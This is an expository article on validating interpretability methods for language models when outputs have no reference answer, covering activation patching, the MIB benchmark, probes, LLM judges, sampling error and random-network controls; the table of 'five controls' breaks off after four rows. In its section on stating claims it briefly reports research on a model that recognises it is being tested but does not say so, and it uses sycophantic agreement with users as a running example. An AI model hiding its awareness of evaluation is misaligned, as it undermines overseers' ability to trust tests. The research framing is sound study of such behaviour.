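# Validating interpretability methods when a model's outputs have no reference answer

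## What a scored answer does for interpretability, and what is lost without one

Interpretability is the study of why an AI model produces the outputs it does. Researchers examine the numbers a model computes between input and output and try to turn them into an explanation that a person can follow. They developed most of their methods on small tasks with one correct answer, such as filling in a name or adding two numbers. But much of what people now ask of language models is open-ended, such as advice, summaries, or a long run of actions by an *agent*, a model that uses software tools and acts on what they return. These tasks have many acceptable responses, and nobody can list them all. This makes explanations harder to test, because researchers use the correct answer at nearly every step of testing, not only to grade the model.

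### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It does this through a series of *layers*, each of which computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still often study because it is small, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. Each layer contains 12 *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a *logit*, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

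Some tools intervene on this computation. *Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measures how the output changes. *Steering* adds a chosen list of numbers, called a direction, to the model's activations to change what it does. Researchers often use patching to look for a *circuit*, a subset of the model's components that they claim carries out a particular behaviour.

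Other tools only read activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect a property, such as a word's part of speech, from activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that probes generally give no causal evidence, because the information may be present without the model using it. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that splits an activation into a few active features from a large dictionary, and a person or another language model then writes a description of each feature.

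Two newer tools give their results in ordinary sentences. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) record activations while the target model reads a text and add them to the oracle's computation at a row of placeholder tokens. A question follows the placeholders, such as whether the sentiment is positive. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and one that rebuilds the activation from that text. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately.

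### Four uses of one correct answer

The obvious next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object of the verb. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigates how GPT-2 small gets this right. A simple procedure would work: list the names, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The paper traces something close to this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

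"Interpretability in the Wild" set out to explain how GPT-2 small succeeds at a task, so it needed prompts that the model completes correctly. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the model gave the indirect object, which is the correct answer, a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time.

They also needed a matched *counterfactual* prompt, a version of the input with one thing changed, to supply the activations for patching. They swapped the names for three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". This keeps the grammar the same but leaves the prompt without a correct answer. Another option is to make Mary the giver, which changes the correct answer to "John". Either way, the researcher knows beforehand how the change should affect the output.

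The third use is measurement. Wang and colleagues used the *logit difference*, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, since the sentence could also continue with a word like "the" or "her". Those continuations don't affect the logit difference, which compares only the two names.

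With a number like this, a researcher can say how much a single component matters. Call the original prompt the clean run and the version with Mary as the giver the corrupted run. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. The researcher now reruns the corrupted prompt, overwrites one head's output with its value from the clean run, and gets 1. The normalised patching score is

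$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{3}{6} = 0.5$$

so this one head restores half of the difference between the runs. The score looks like a percentage but isn't one. A patched value of 5 would give about 1.17, and a patched value of −3 would give about −0.17. Barez and colleagues point out a worse problem: when the clean and corrupted runs give nearly the same value, the denominator is close to zero and the score can become enormous. With Mary and John a researcher avoids this by choosing prompts whose answers differ. That is harder to arrange when nobody knows what the answers should be.

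Lastly, the correct answer lets researchers score a whole circuit. Wang and colleagues kept their 26 heads and replaced all other attention output with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. This kind of agreement is called *faithfulness*, which means how closely an explanation matches what produced the output, rather than how convincing it sounds.

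### The standard benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) built these uses into a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its four tasks are indirect object identification, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and multiple-choice grade-school science questions. The answer is always a name, a number or a letter. Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts, because the choice of counterfactual partly defines the task. For example, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the experiment measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random one, not whether it can identify the indirect object.

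One track of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the correct answers to the original and the counterfactual prompt, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component overwritten. This is the patching score again, with the empty circuit as the zero point. A method could look good merely because someone picked a flattering circuit size, so Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them, and report two areas. The first, CPR, is the area under the curve of $f$ and rewards circuits that do the task well. The second, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, and it is zero when the circuits behave just like the model. A circuit that outperforms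 the full model, at $f = 1.3$ say, gains on CPR and loses on CMD. For the indirect object task on GPT-2 small, random circuits have a CMD of 0.75 and the best method gets 0.02.

The other track starts from a hypothesis about the steps of the computation. For example, adding 17 + 25 requires carrying a one. A researcher hypothesizes that certain features of an activation store the carry, and replaces them with their values from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer 32. The score is the share of such swaps in which the model's output matches the hypothesis's prediction. Mueller and colleagues found that *distributed alignment search*, which uses the hypothesis to learn where a variable is stored, did best overall, while SAE features did no better than the raw numbers in the activation.

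Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, ran the benchmark as an open contest that drew ten methods. They used only tasks on which the model being studied was at least 75% accurate, and for the second track they added questions about cities, such as which continent Paris is on. Entrants improved on earlier circuit-finding methods by averaging several of them and by discarding connections whose effect changed sign from sample to sample. It's hard to see how anyone could have compared methods this finely if each prompt hadn't had one correct answer.

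### A reference answer is not a known cause

A test of an explanation can lack a *reference answer*, a *known cause*, or both. A reference answer is an output known in advance to be correct. A known cause is a true explanation of the behaviour that is available independently of the method under test. Scored tasks supply a reference answer but rarely a known cause. For example, researchers knew that the correct next word was "Mary", but they had no independent explanation of how GPT-2 small arrives at it.

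When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that copy the name to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead. A smaller circuit without these backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the fuller circuit did, even though it left out part of the mechanism. Even for the fuller circuit, an automated search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 between the two. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that a faithful circuit can also combine several distinct mechanisms.

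The arithmetic task has the same gap. Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, gets 96% of the additions right, and Mueller and colleagues tested the carry hypothesis only on problems the model had answered correctly. Distributed alignment search reached only 65% agreement at its best layer. We can't tell from the correct sums whether the search missed the carry or Llama adds in some other way.

Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do the indirect object task with a circuit they had designed, so that the cause of its behavior was known. They could then score how well a method ranks the true connections above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. Patching every connection one at a time, which had the best CMD on GPT-2 small, scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 of their random ranking. This comparison calls for some caution because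 the two models differ and Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples. But researchers can detect that a ranking is worse than chance only on a model whose circuit they know. Arad and colleagues give no score on that model for any of the circuit-finding methods entered in their contest.

Karvonen and colleagues studied the reverse case when they tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The hints have no reference answer because no single hint is correct, but the secret word is known. Most conversations with a chatbot have neither a reference answer nor a known fact like the secret word.

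Without a known cause, it is hard even to say what a correct explanation would look like. Suppose one method indicates that an image classifier recognises cats by their ears and whiskers, and another indicates that it uses eyes and tails. Both explanations are readable and plausible. The network's weights contain the exact truth, but no human can read it there, while "this model classifies cats" is readable but leaves out nearly everything. A useful explanation lies somewhere between the two, and there is nothing to check it against. Sanity checks can eliminate a method that ignores the weights altogether, but they can't show which of two passing methods is right. If people pick the explanation that looks more sensible, they favour what they already expected to find.

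One response is to test methods on models whose correct explanation is known. If a model adds up its inputs, each input's contribution is its own value, and a method that reports anything else is clearly wrong. The trained indirect object model is a more elaborate version of the same idea. However, a method may pass on a toy model and still fail on a real network, whose structure is more complex and may be complex in a different way.

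A deeper objection is that nobody can mark an interpretation of numbers as right or wrong without a prior account of the thing they are said to be, such as a representation of a car or the components of a signal. This is easy to miss in toy problems because their concepts are already defined. Mueller and colleagues could score the carry only because carrying has a standard definition. The objection has more force for open-ended behaviour, where explanations tend to use words like "planning" or "suspicion" that have no comparable definition in terms of activations.

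The shortage also affects how researchers build their tools. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples, with questions about the personality that a system prompt prescribes, the sentiment of a review, or the words just before or after a passage. The answers come from the text, so they don't show how the model interpreted it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this as the core limitation of such training, which can only use cases where researchers can find out what an activation encodes.

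### Wrong answers have causes too

Mueller and colleagues excluded every wrong answer from the second track of their benchmark. This was a choice of scope, since wrong outputs also have causes. The carry test even counts 32, a wrong sum, as the right prediction for 17 + 25 after the swap.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) studies the failures of GPT-2 small on 300 indirect object prompts. It counts an answer as correct only if the first word the model generates matches the name exactly, which is stricter than checking whether the model ranks "Mary" above "John". Accuracy was 79.7%. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys", and on 19 of the other 255. An SAE feature labelled as referring to cryptographic keys was about 56 times as strong on failures as on successes. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature's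 contribution, accuracy on the keys prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. It should have risen if the feature had caused the errors, for example by making the model take door keys for encryption keys and lose track of the names.

That study used the reference answer only to sort the runs into two groups and to check whether the intervention moved any run from one group to the other. Another clear rule for sorting outputs could do the same, even one unrelated to correctness.

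### What fails for open-ended outputs

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model sides with a user who asks for advice about a quarrel with a friend. The researcher can still choose prompts where the model often takes the user's side, and can still write a counterfactual, for example by changing who started the quarrel, although nobody can say exactly what the new reply should be. But the logit difference fails outright, because no pair of tokens contains the decision. A reply that sides with the user can open in many ways and may not take sides until its third paragraph. Faithfulness can't be calculated either, because the $m$ in its formula is undefined until someone supplies another measure. Barez and colleagues note that most circuit-finding methods explain the generation of one specific token, and that it remains difficult to summarise the computation behind a behaviour spread over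 many tokens.

Other outputs are short but depend on their context. Whether a person should take ibuprofen can have a yes-or-no answer, so the logit difference can still be measured, but the prompts are harder to choose because each patient history needs its own answer. A clean counterfactual is even harder to construct. Adding kidney disease to the conversation also makes it longer, more medical and more worrying, and any of these could change the answer. A circuit may also have a good average faithfulness score over many such conversations even though the average combines several mechanisms.

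Agent runs sometimes have a checkable result, such as whether a program passes its tests. The researcher can use this result to select successful runs, but not to identify which of several hundred steps mattered. The two runs in a counterfactual pair also diverge quickly. Once the agent opens a different file in one run, the computer returns different text and the agent's next action changes. The later steps of that run soon have no counterparts in the other from which to patch. A logit difference can still measure an isolated choice, such as whether to confirm a deletion. Scoring a circuit over the whole run would mean letting the circuit operate the computer by itself, and a single mistyped command could end the run for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study.

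## Stating the claim and measuring an open-ended output

Before experimenting, a researcher has to decide exactly what the explanation claims and what to measure in place of the scored answer. Both are easy to leave vague. In the earlier example of the model that sides with a user in a quarrel with a friend, "the model is sycophantic" could mean that a phrase in the prompt triggered the reply, or that some component inside the model produces flattery. These claims need different experiments.

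### Four kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of the prompt caused the behaviour | The model takes the user's side because the user mentions the friend's past lies | The model takes the user's side just as often when the prompt leaves out the lies and keeps everything else |
| Information is present in an activation | The activation at the last token of the prompt contains who started the quarrel | On new prompts, probes of several types do no better than guessing |
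| A component produces the behaviour | One SAE feature makes the model take the user's side | Removing that feature changes the behaviour no more than removing a random one |
| The model holds an unspoken belief | The model believes that the user only wants reassurance | The behaviour stays the same when the user plainly wants criticism, and the belief's other expected effects don't appear either |

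A claim also needs a scope and a size, because a vague claim such as "the lies matter" is consistent with almost any result. An experiment could disprove a more specific claim, such as "on prompts about quarrels between friends, leaving out the lies lowers the share of replies that take the user's side by at least 30 percentage points."

Researchers often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. Since a probe can find information that the model never uses, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends changing the information to see whether anything downstream changes. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) shows a large gap between the information a model contains and the information it uses. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of guessing. *Decodability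 is Not Causality* (2026) compares the SAE features that a probe relies on with those that most affect a model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing features that were in both groups flipped the model's answer substantially more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

Failed tests can also mislead. Barez and colleagues note that low probe accuracy may only mean that the probe is too simple, which is why the table specifies several types of probe. When a component is removed, the behaviour may persist because other components take over, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. This result refutes the claim that the behaviour depends on the component, but the component may still produce the behaviour in normal use.

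The opposite mistake is to claim too much from a successful intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that patching can show that changing a component is enough to shift the output on the tested prompts, but not that the component is necessary or the only one that could do this. In a pilot study, they compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them, and about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. That count depends heavily on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which may just be a convention of the field. But the wording is easy to fix. A researcher who has only trained a probe can write "refusal is decodable from this layer".

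Claims about a model's beliefs are the hardest to test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises it is being tested but doesn't say so. No clean counterfactual exists to show whether this recognition drove the model's behaviour, because any edit that makes the test look like real use also changes other things about the prompt.

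### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that interpretability could expose bad reasoning behind outputs that look fine, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and on inputs unlike the original ones, which is closer to robustness than to repeating the analysis. It is predictive if it states in advance what the model will do under new conditions.

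In their main example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The translation is valid, because Spanish requires a gender and the English gives none. The question is whether the model chose the masculine because of the profession. Suppose one neuron determines the word "el", and suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could then stand for "doctor", which would suggest bias, or for "male", which would not. No example from that data can distinguish the two readings, but a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse can, because the readings predict different activations for it.

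Lee, Liu and colleagues find that current methods often fall short of this. Changing one SAE feature may affect several behaviours, the effect can vary between similar inputs, and several features may seem to control the same behaviour. They cite a refusal feature from chat-formatted text that failed to generalise to web text. They also grade four families of methods. Attention maps meet none of the standards, SAEs fail on reproducibility, and probing is reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive. Concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through expert-defined concepts, are falsifiable but not predictive. These grades are judgements from a position paper, not measurements. The standards seem more useful for grading individual claims than whole families of methods, since a probing claim can be falsifiable or not depending on how someone words it.

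Some researchers would skip much of this and judge a tool by whether it helps with a well-chosen practical task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task carries over to others only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. They note that probes built on SAE features have failed when the inputs changed. Their argument is especially strong for open-ended behaviour, because nobody can list all the inputs the tool will later be used on.

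### What to measure instead of the right answer

Some open-ended tasks have parts that can be checked mechanically. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka recommends using such checks wherever possible, for example by running generated code against tests or checking whether a cited passage contains the evidence. For the other parts, researchers have to choose among imperfect measures.

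The cheapest is the log-probability of the response the model already gave. The researcher keeps the response fixed, changes the prompt or the model's internals, and calculates how probable the same words are now:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y$ is the original response of $\ell$ tokens and $x$ is the changed prompt. This measure needs no judge or new samples and detects small effects, but it measures wording. Suppose an edit to the prompt cuts the probability of one decisive word in a 200-token reply, the "right" in "you were right", from 0.9 to 0.1. The word's log-probability falls by 2.2, so the average falls by only 0.011. An edit that makes the model slightly more formal could lower every token's log-probability by 0.05 and appear almost five times as important. The formula also conditions each token on the original words before it, so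 once "you were right" is in the text, the rest of the reply may stay probable whatever the new prompt contains.

The *KL divergence* compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens before the change, $P$, with the distribution after it, $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't have to guess which words matter. The result is zero only if no token's probability changed, but it doesn't show what changed. The divergence is 0.081 if "right" goes from 60% to 40% and "wrong" from 40% to 60%, and it is the same if "friend" and "pal" change by those amounts. To compare complete responses, a researcher can sample them from the original model and average the drop in their total log-probability, but this also counts every change of wording.

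*Semantic similarity* can be computed from text alone. A separate model turns the original and new responses into lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$. A related measure, BERTScore, matches the two texts word by word. Both penalise paraphrase less than log-probability does, but they may give a high score to "you should apologise" and "you shouldn't apologise", which share a topic and most of their words. The original response is also just one sample, and two responses to the same prompt will differ, so the researcher needs to know how similar such responses usually are before interpreting a lower score.

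A *behaviour rate* measures the claim more directly. The researcher writes one yes/no question, such as "Does the reply tell the user that they were in the right?", and samples many responses to each version of the prompt. An *LLM judge*, a language model that classifies or scores another model's output, answers the question for every response, and the rate is the share of yes answers. In CHIVE, an automated pipeline for explaining behaviour by editing prompts, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues choose the question before testing any edits and keep it the same, so the rates within one investigation are comparable. Researchers can also calculate a behaviour rate when they resample a reasoning trace from the middle.

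The measured rate depends heavily on how the question is worded. One CHIVE question is whether a reply misstates the range of a random-number function, and a reply that gives no range counts as a no. This rule settles the borderline cases, but it also means that an edit could lower the rate by leading the model to omit the range instead of correcting the mistake. A yes/no count also ignores degree, so a reply that mildly agrees with the user and one that urges them to end a friendship both count as yes.

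A rubric score records how good a response is by having a judge rate it, say from 1 to 5, against a written description of each level. Raschka prefers a separate score for each criterion, plus explicit checks for serious failures, because good style can raise the average score of a response whose central claim is false. Judges also give most responses high scores, which makes the responses hard to tell apart. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested how often a judge gives the preferred response in a pair a strictly higher rating on a 1–5 scale. Llama 70B did so 50.1% of the time, and InternLM2.5 20B only 16.9%. If the judge's probabilities are available, a researcher can use the expected rating, $\sum_r r \cdot P(r)$. For example, if the judge assigns 40% probability to a rating of 3 and 60% to a rating of 4, the score is 3.6.

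For most claims about open-ended behaviour, a behaviour rate is probably the best main measure, because it is the only one here that a reader can check by reading a response and judging whether it shows the behaviour. Log-probability takes little compute, so it works well as a first pass for choosing which edits to test by sampling.

### Tracing a generated text to its context

The choice of measure can change the explanation. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced MExGen, which scores each part of a context, such as a news article, by its influence on the text a model generated from it. MExGen splits the context into units such as sentences, removes some of them, and uses one of the measures above to quantify how much the output changes.

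The simplest version removes one unit at a time and scores each unit by how much the measure falls. But if two sentences state the same fact, removing only one may not change the measure. Two other versions, C-LIME and L-SHAP, also remove small groups of units, which can catch such cases. C-LIME fits a linear model that predicts the measure based on which units are present, and L-SHAP averages a unit's effect over combinations of its neighbours. MExGen then splits only the highest-scoring units into phrases or words, so that a long article doesn't require thousands of model runs.

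In the paper's illustration, a model reads a short biography of Beyoncé and is asked where she was born. It answers that she "was born and raised in Houston". When two words are removed from the context, it answers that she "was born in Houston". The new answer is just as good, but its score falls from 1.0 to 0.4.

To evaluate the explanations, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scoring parts first, up to 20% of the tokens, and plotted the fall in the measure. A larger area under this curve means that the method found parts that mattered more. C-LIME beat the existing method PartitionSHAP on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. With Llama-3-8B answering questions about a passage, the area was 56.4 for C-LIME and 38.5 for PartitionSHAP. The exception was Flan-UL2 summarising news stories, where C-LIME had 32.1 and PartitionSHAP 33.2. The simpler method of removing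 one unit at a time was never more than 2.5 below the best of the more elaborate versions.

They also asked models to rank the parts of the context themselves. On one news dataset, with log-probability as the measure, C-LIME scored 17.3 and the rankings by Granite-3.3-8B, a small IBM model, scored 7.1. The gap was smaller for the much larger DeepSeek-V3 with a text-based measure: C-LIME scored 14.1 and the model's own rankings scored 13.5.

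The evaluation is partly circular, because the same measure usually both produced the scores and evaluated them, and explanations generally did best when it did. In one summarisation test, the scores from log-probability had rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with those from text-based measures, which correlated at 0.68 to 0.95 with each other. So a sentence that matters a lot by one measure may matter little by another. C-LIME sometimes beat PartitionSHAP even when the measures differed, which suggests that its advantage isn't only an artefact of matching them.

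Asking people doesn't settle which measure is right. Of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought the BERTScore version better explained how the model wrote its summary, and 35% chose log-probability. Yet the log-probability explanations had performed best across measures. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the survey shows how faithful an explanation seems to people, which may differ from how faithful it is.

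### Checking a judge against human labels

The accuracy of a behaviour rate depends on the judge that labels the responses. To check the judge, people answer the same yes/no question about a sample of responses, without knowing which version of the prompt produced each one. Raschka advises measuring how well the human reviewers agree with one another, then checking the judge separately on each criterion, since a judge that is reliable on writing quality may be unreliable on mathematics.

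The labels give two numbers. *Sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of true yes cases that the judge marks yes, and *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of true no cases that it marks no. If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. This judge would report the behaviour in 30% of responses even if it never occurred, so if it reports 30%, the corrected estimate is $(0.3 + 0.7 - 1)/0.6 = 0$.

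Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate that, for this judge and this result, the correction needs about 200 labels to give a 95% interval less than 10 points wide, however many responses the judge reads. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better. It brought the bias close to zero for all six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average. None of the seven judges they examined there was accurate enough for the method to beat the simpler approach of having people label test responses directly, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

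Validation experiments usually compare two versions of a prompt, A and B, which makes things easier. Subtracting one reported rate from the other cancels the constant term:

$$p_A - p_B = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

With the judge above, a true drop of 50 points appears as a drop of 30. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, its errors shrink a measured effect but don't create one. If an edit makes replies longer and the judge misreads long replies more often, the measured rates can differ even when the true rates don't, so people should label responses from both versions. The choice of correction also matters, because the true rate is supposed to differ in a counterfactual experiment. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that their correction stays unbiased when the true rate differs between the labelled sample and the test responses, while several alternatives do not.

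### Verdicts that change with the answer format

Checking an LLM judge against human labels validates it only for the answer format used in the check. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma-3-12B compared two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked to choose between similar and dissimilar.

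Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to separate late components that turn a shared internal judgement into each format's answer. To test this, they copied the activations of the shared components from a prompt with a top rating into a yes/no prompt that should get a "No". Qwen2.5-7B switched to a positive answer in at least 99% of cases on four of five tasks. Gemma-3-27B did so in 96.8% of cases on sentence similarity but in no more than 5.3% on any other task. The account therefore fits Qwen2.5-7B well, but they concede that the supposedly shared judgement may depend on the format in the other models.

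In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same 15,406 responses using five formats. With yes/no verdicts, responses tied for the top score on 77–78% of prompts. A scale from 0 to 100 had only as much resolution as 7 to 12 equally used levels, because the judges mostly chose multiples of five. When comparing two copies of the same response, one judge called a tie only 42.3% of the time and otherwise tended to favour whichever copy came first. Gondara and colleagues advise against using yes/no verdicts to select the best responses. Their objection matters less for a behaviour rate, which counts yes answers rather than ranking responses.

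The formats can also disagree about which response is better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that a judge often gives one response the higher direct score but prefers the other when comparing them side by side. Leading models were more consistent, but still did poorly on hard cases. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.03) between rankings of judges on a three-level scale and on a two-level one. However, it produced the two-level ranking by counting every middle verdict as correct, which rewarded judges that hedged. The low correlation is therefore better evidence against merging categories afterwards than against the judges.

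*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that this inconsistency is less damaging, because the comparisons that produce most of it often matter least for recovering how people rank models. This helps more with leaderboards than with estimating a behaviour rate, where borderline responses can make up much of the count.

Researchers should fix the judge, the question and the verdict format before the first experiment, and repeat some of the verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes a judge's consistency over repeated runs from the agreement between different judges. Neither establishes accuracy, because judges can repeat or share a mistake. Software should also be able to read the verdicts reliably. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), software could not read about 24% of one judge's free-text verdicts, compared with almost none of another's, and the remedy was to require a fixed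 structure.

### How many responses to sample

Even a perfect judge leaves sampling error, because the same prompt gives different responses each time. With $n$ responses to each version of a prompt, the 95% margin on the difference between two rates is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

When both true rates are near 50%, 30 responses from each version give a 95% margin of error of $1.96\sqrt{0.5/30} = 0.25$, or 25 percentage points, on the difference between the rates. With 10 responses from each, the margin is 44 points. A fall from 60% to 40% is within the margin at either sample size. Halving the margin takes four times as many responses, and a margin of 10 points takes about 190 from each version.

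Large effects are still easy to see. When Karvonen, Ong and colleagues renamed the parameters of the random-number function, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, down from 26 of 30. That is a drop of 83 points, with a margin of error of only about 14 points because rates near 0% or 100% vary less. To limit the effect of noise, they count an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moves by at least 50 points, and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moves by at most 15. With 30 responses and a true rate of 50%, an edit with no effect would pass the 50-point threshold about once in 7,000 tries. With 10 responses, the number per prompt in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), it would pass about 4% of the time. That false-positive rate may be tolerable in training data with thousands of examples, but 10 responses are a poor basis for a claim about one edit.

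Showing that an edit has no effect is harder, and most of the refutations in the table above rest on finding no change. With 30 responses and a true rate of 50%, an edit that does nothing will appear to move the rate by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time. A measured change of 15 points is also compatible with a true change of 40. Refuting a claim by finding no change therefore takes more responses than confirming a large effect.

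Rare behaviours are also easy to miss. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues investigate only behaviours that occur in at least 30% of responses. If a model does something dangerous in 2% of its responses, a batch of 30 will more often than not contain no example of it.

The formula covers only the prompts the researcher used. Three hundred replies about one quarrel are weak evidence about quarrels in general, so a broad claim needs many prompts as well as many responses. Correcting for the judge's errors widens the margin further. With the earlier sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7, the researcher divides the difference by 0.6, so a margin of 25 points becomes about 42.

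## Ruling out chance findings and rival explanations

The method of analysis can still mislead a researcher who has stated a claim and sampled enough responses. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted emotional situations, because it tested a great many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

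*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It collects cases in which a standard method gave a plausible explanation of a network that had learned nothing because its weights were random. Maps of the pixels that matter to an image classifier can look sensible even when its weights have been randomised. Probes recover information from random networks, SAEs find seemingly interpretable features in them, and even methods that use interventions to test for a hypothesised algorithm can find that algorithm in a random network.

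The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should specify what the explanation has to predict, which kinds of explanation are candidates, and how to measure the error, then report the uncertainty and test the result against stated alternatives.

### Comparing a result with random networks

The simplest alternative is that the result has nothing to do with what the network learned. To test this, the researcher runs the same method on $B$ copies of the network, each with new random weights. If $T$ is the score, such as a probe's accuracy, the p-value is

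$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies with } T \ge T_{\text{trained}}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 copies it is about 0.0099.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to BERT, an older language model from Google, using probes that distinguish positive from negative film reviews. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did it do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still passes on some information about which words it received, and a word like "terrible" is a good clue by itself. The probe's accuracy is real, so correcting for multiple tests wouldn't remove it, but it isn't evidence that BERT learned to compute sentiment. The later layers did somewhat better than the random copies, so a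 larger experiment might find a real difference.

The same control can also support a claim. Probes on Pythia-160M, a small open model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial word representations already explained about 45% of the variation in location. Adding random layers on top reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. If the trained layers had been compared only with guessing, they would have seemed to add information that the initial representations already contained.

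A random network is harder to use as a control for open-ended behaviour, because it can't write a reply and so has no meaningful behaviour rate. A researcher can still feed it saved conversations and train a probe on its activations. But to test a claim about what produces the behaviour, they need a model that can write replies as the control.

### Five controls

| Control | Procedure | What failure looks like |
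|---|---|---|
| Random network | Randomise the weights, feed in the same texts and repeat the whole analysis | The random networks score about as well as the trained one |
| Shuffled labels | Keep the activations, shuffle the labels among the examples and retrain the probe | The probe does about as well with shuffled labels |
| Random direction | Add or remove a random direction of equal size at the same layer and tokens | The behaviour rate changes about as much |
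| New seeds | Repeat every step that involves chance, such as training an SAE | The feature or circuit disappears, or its description changes |
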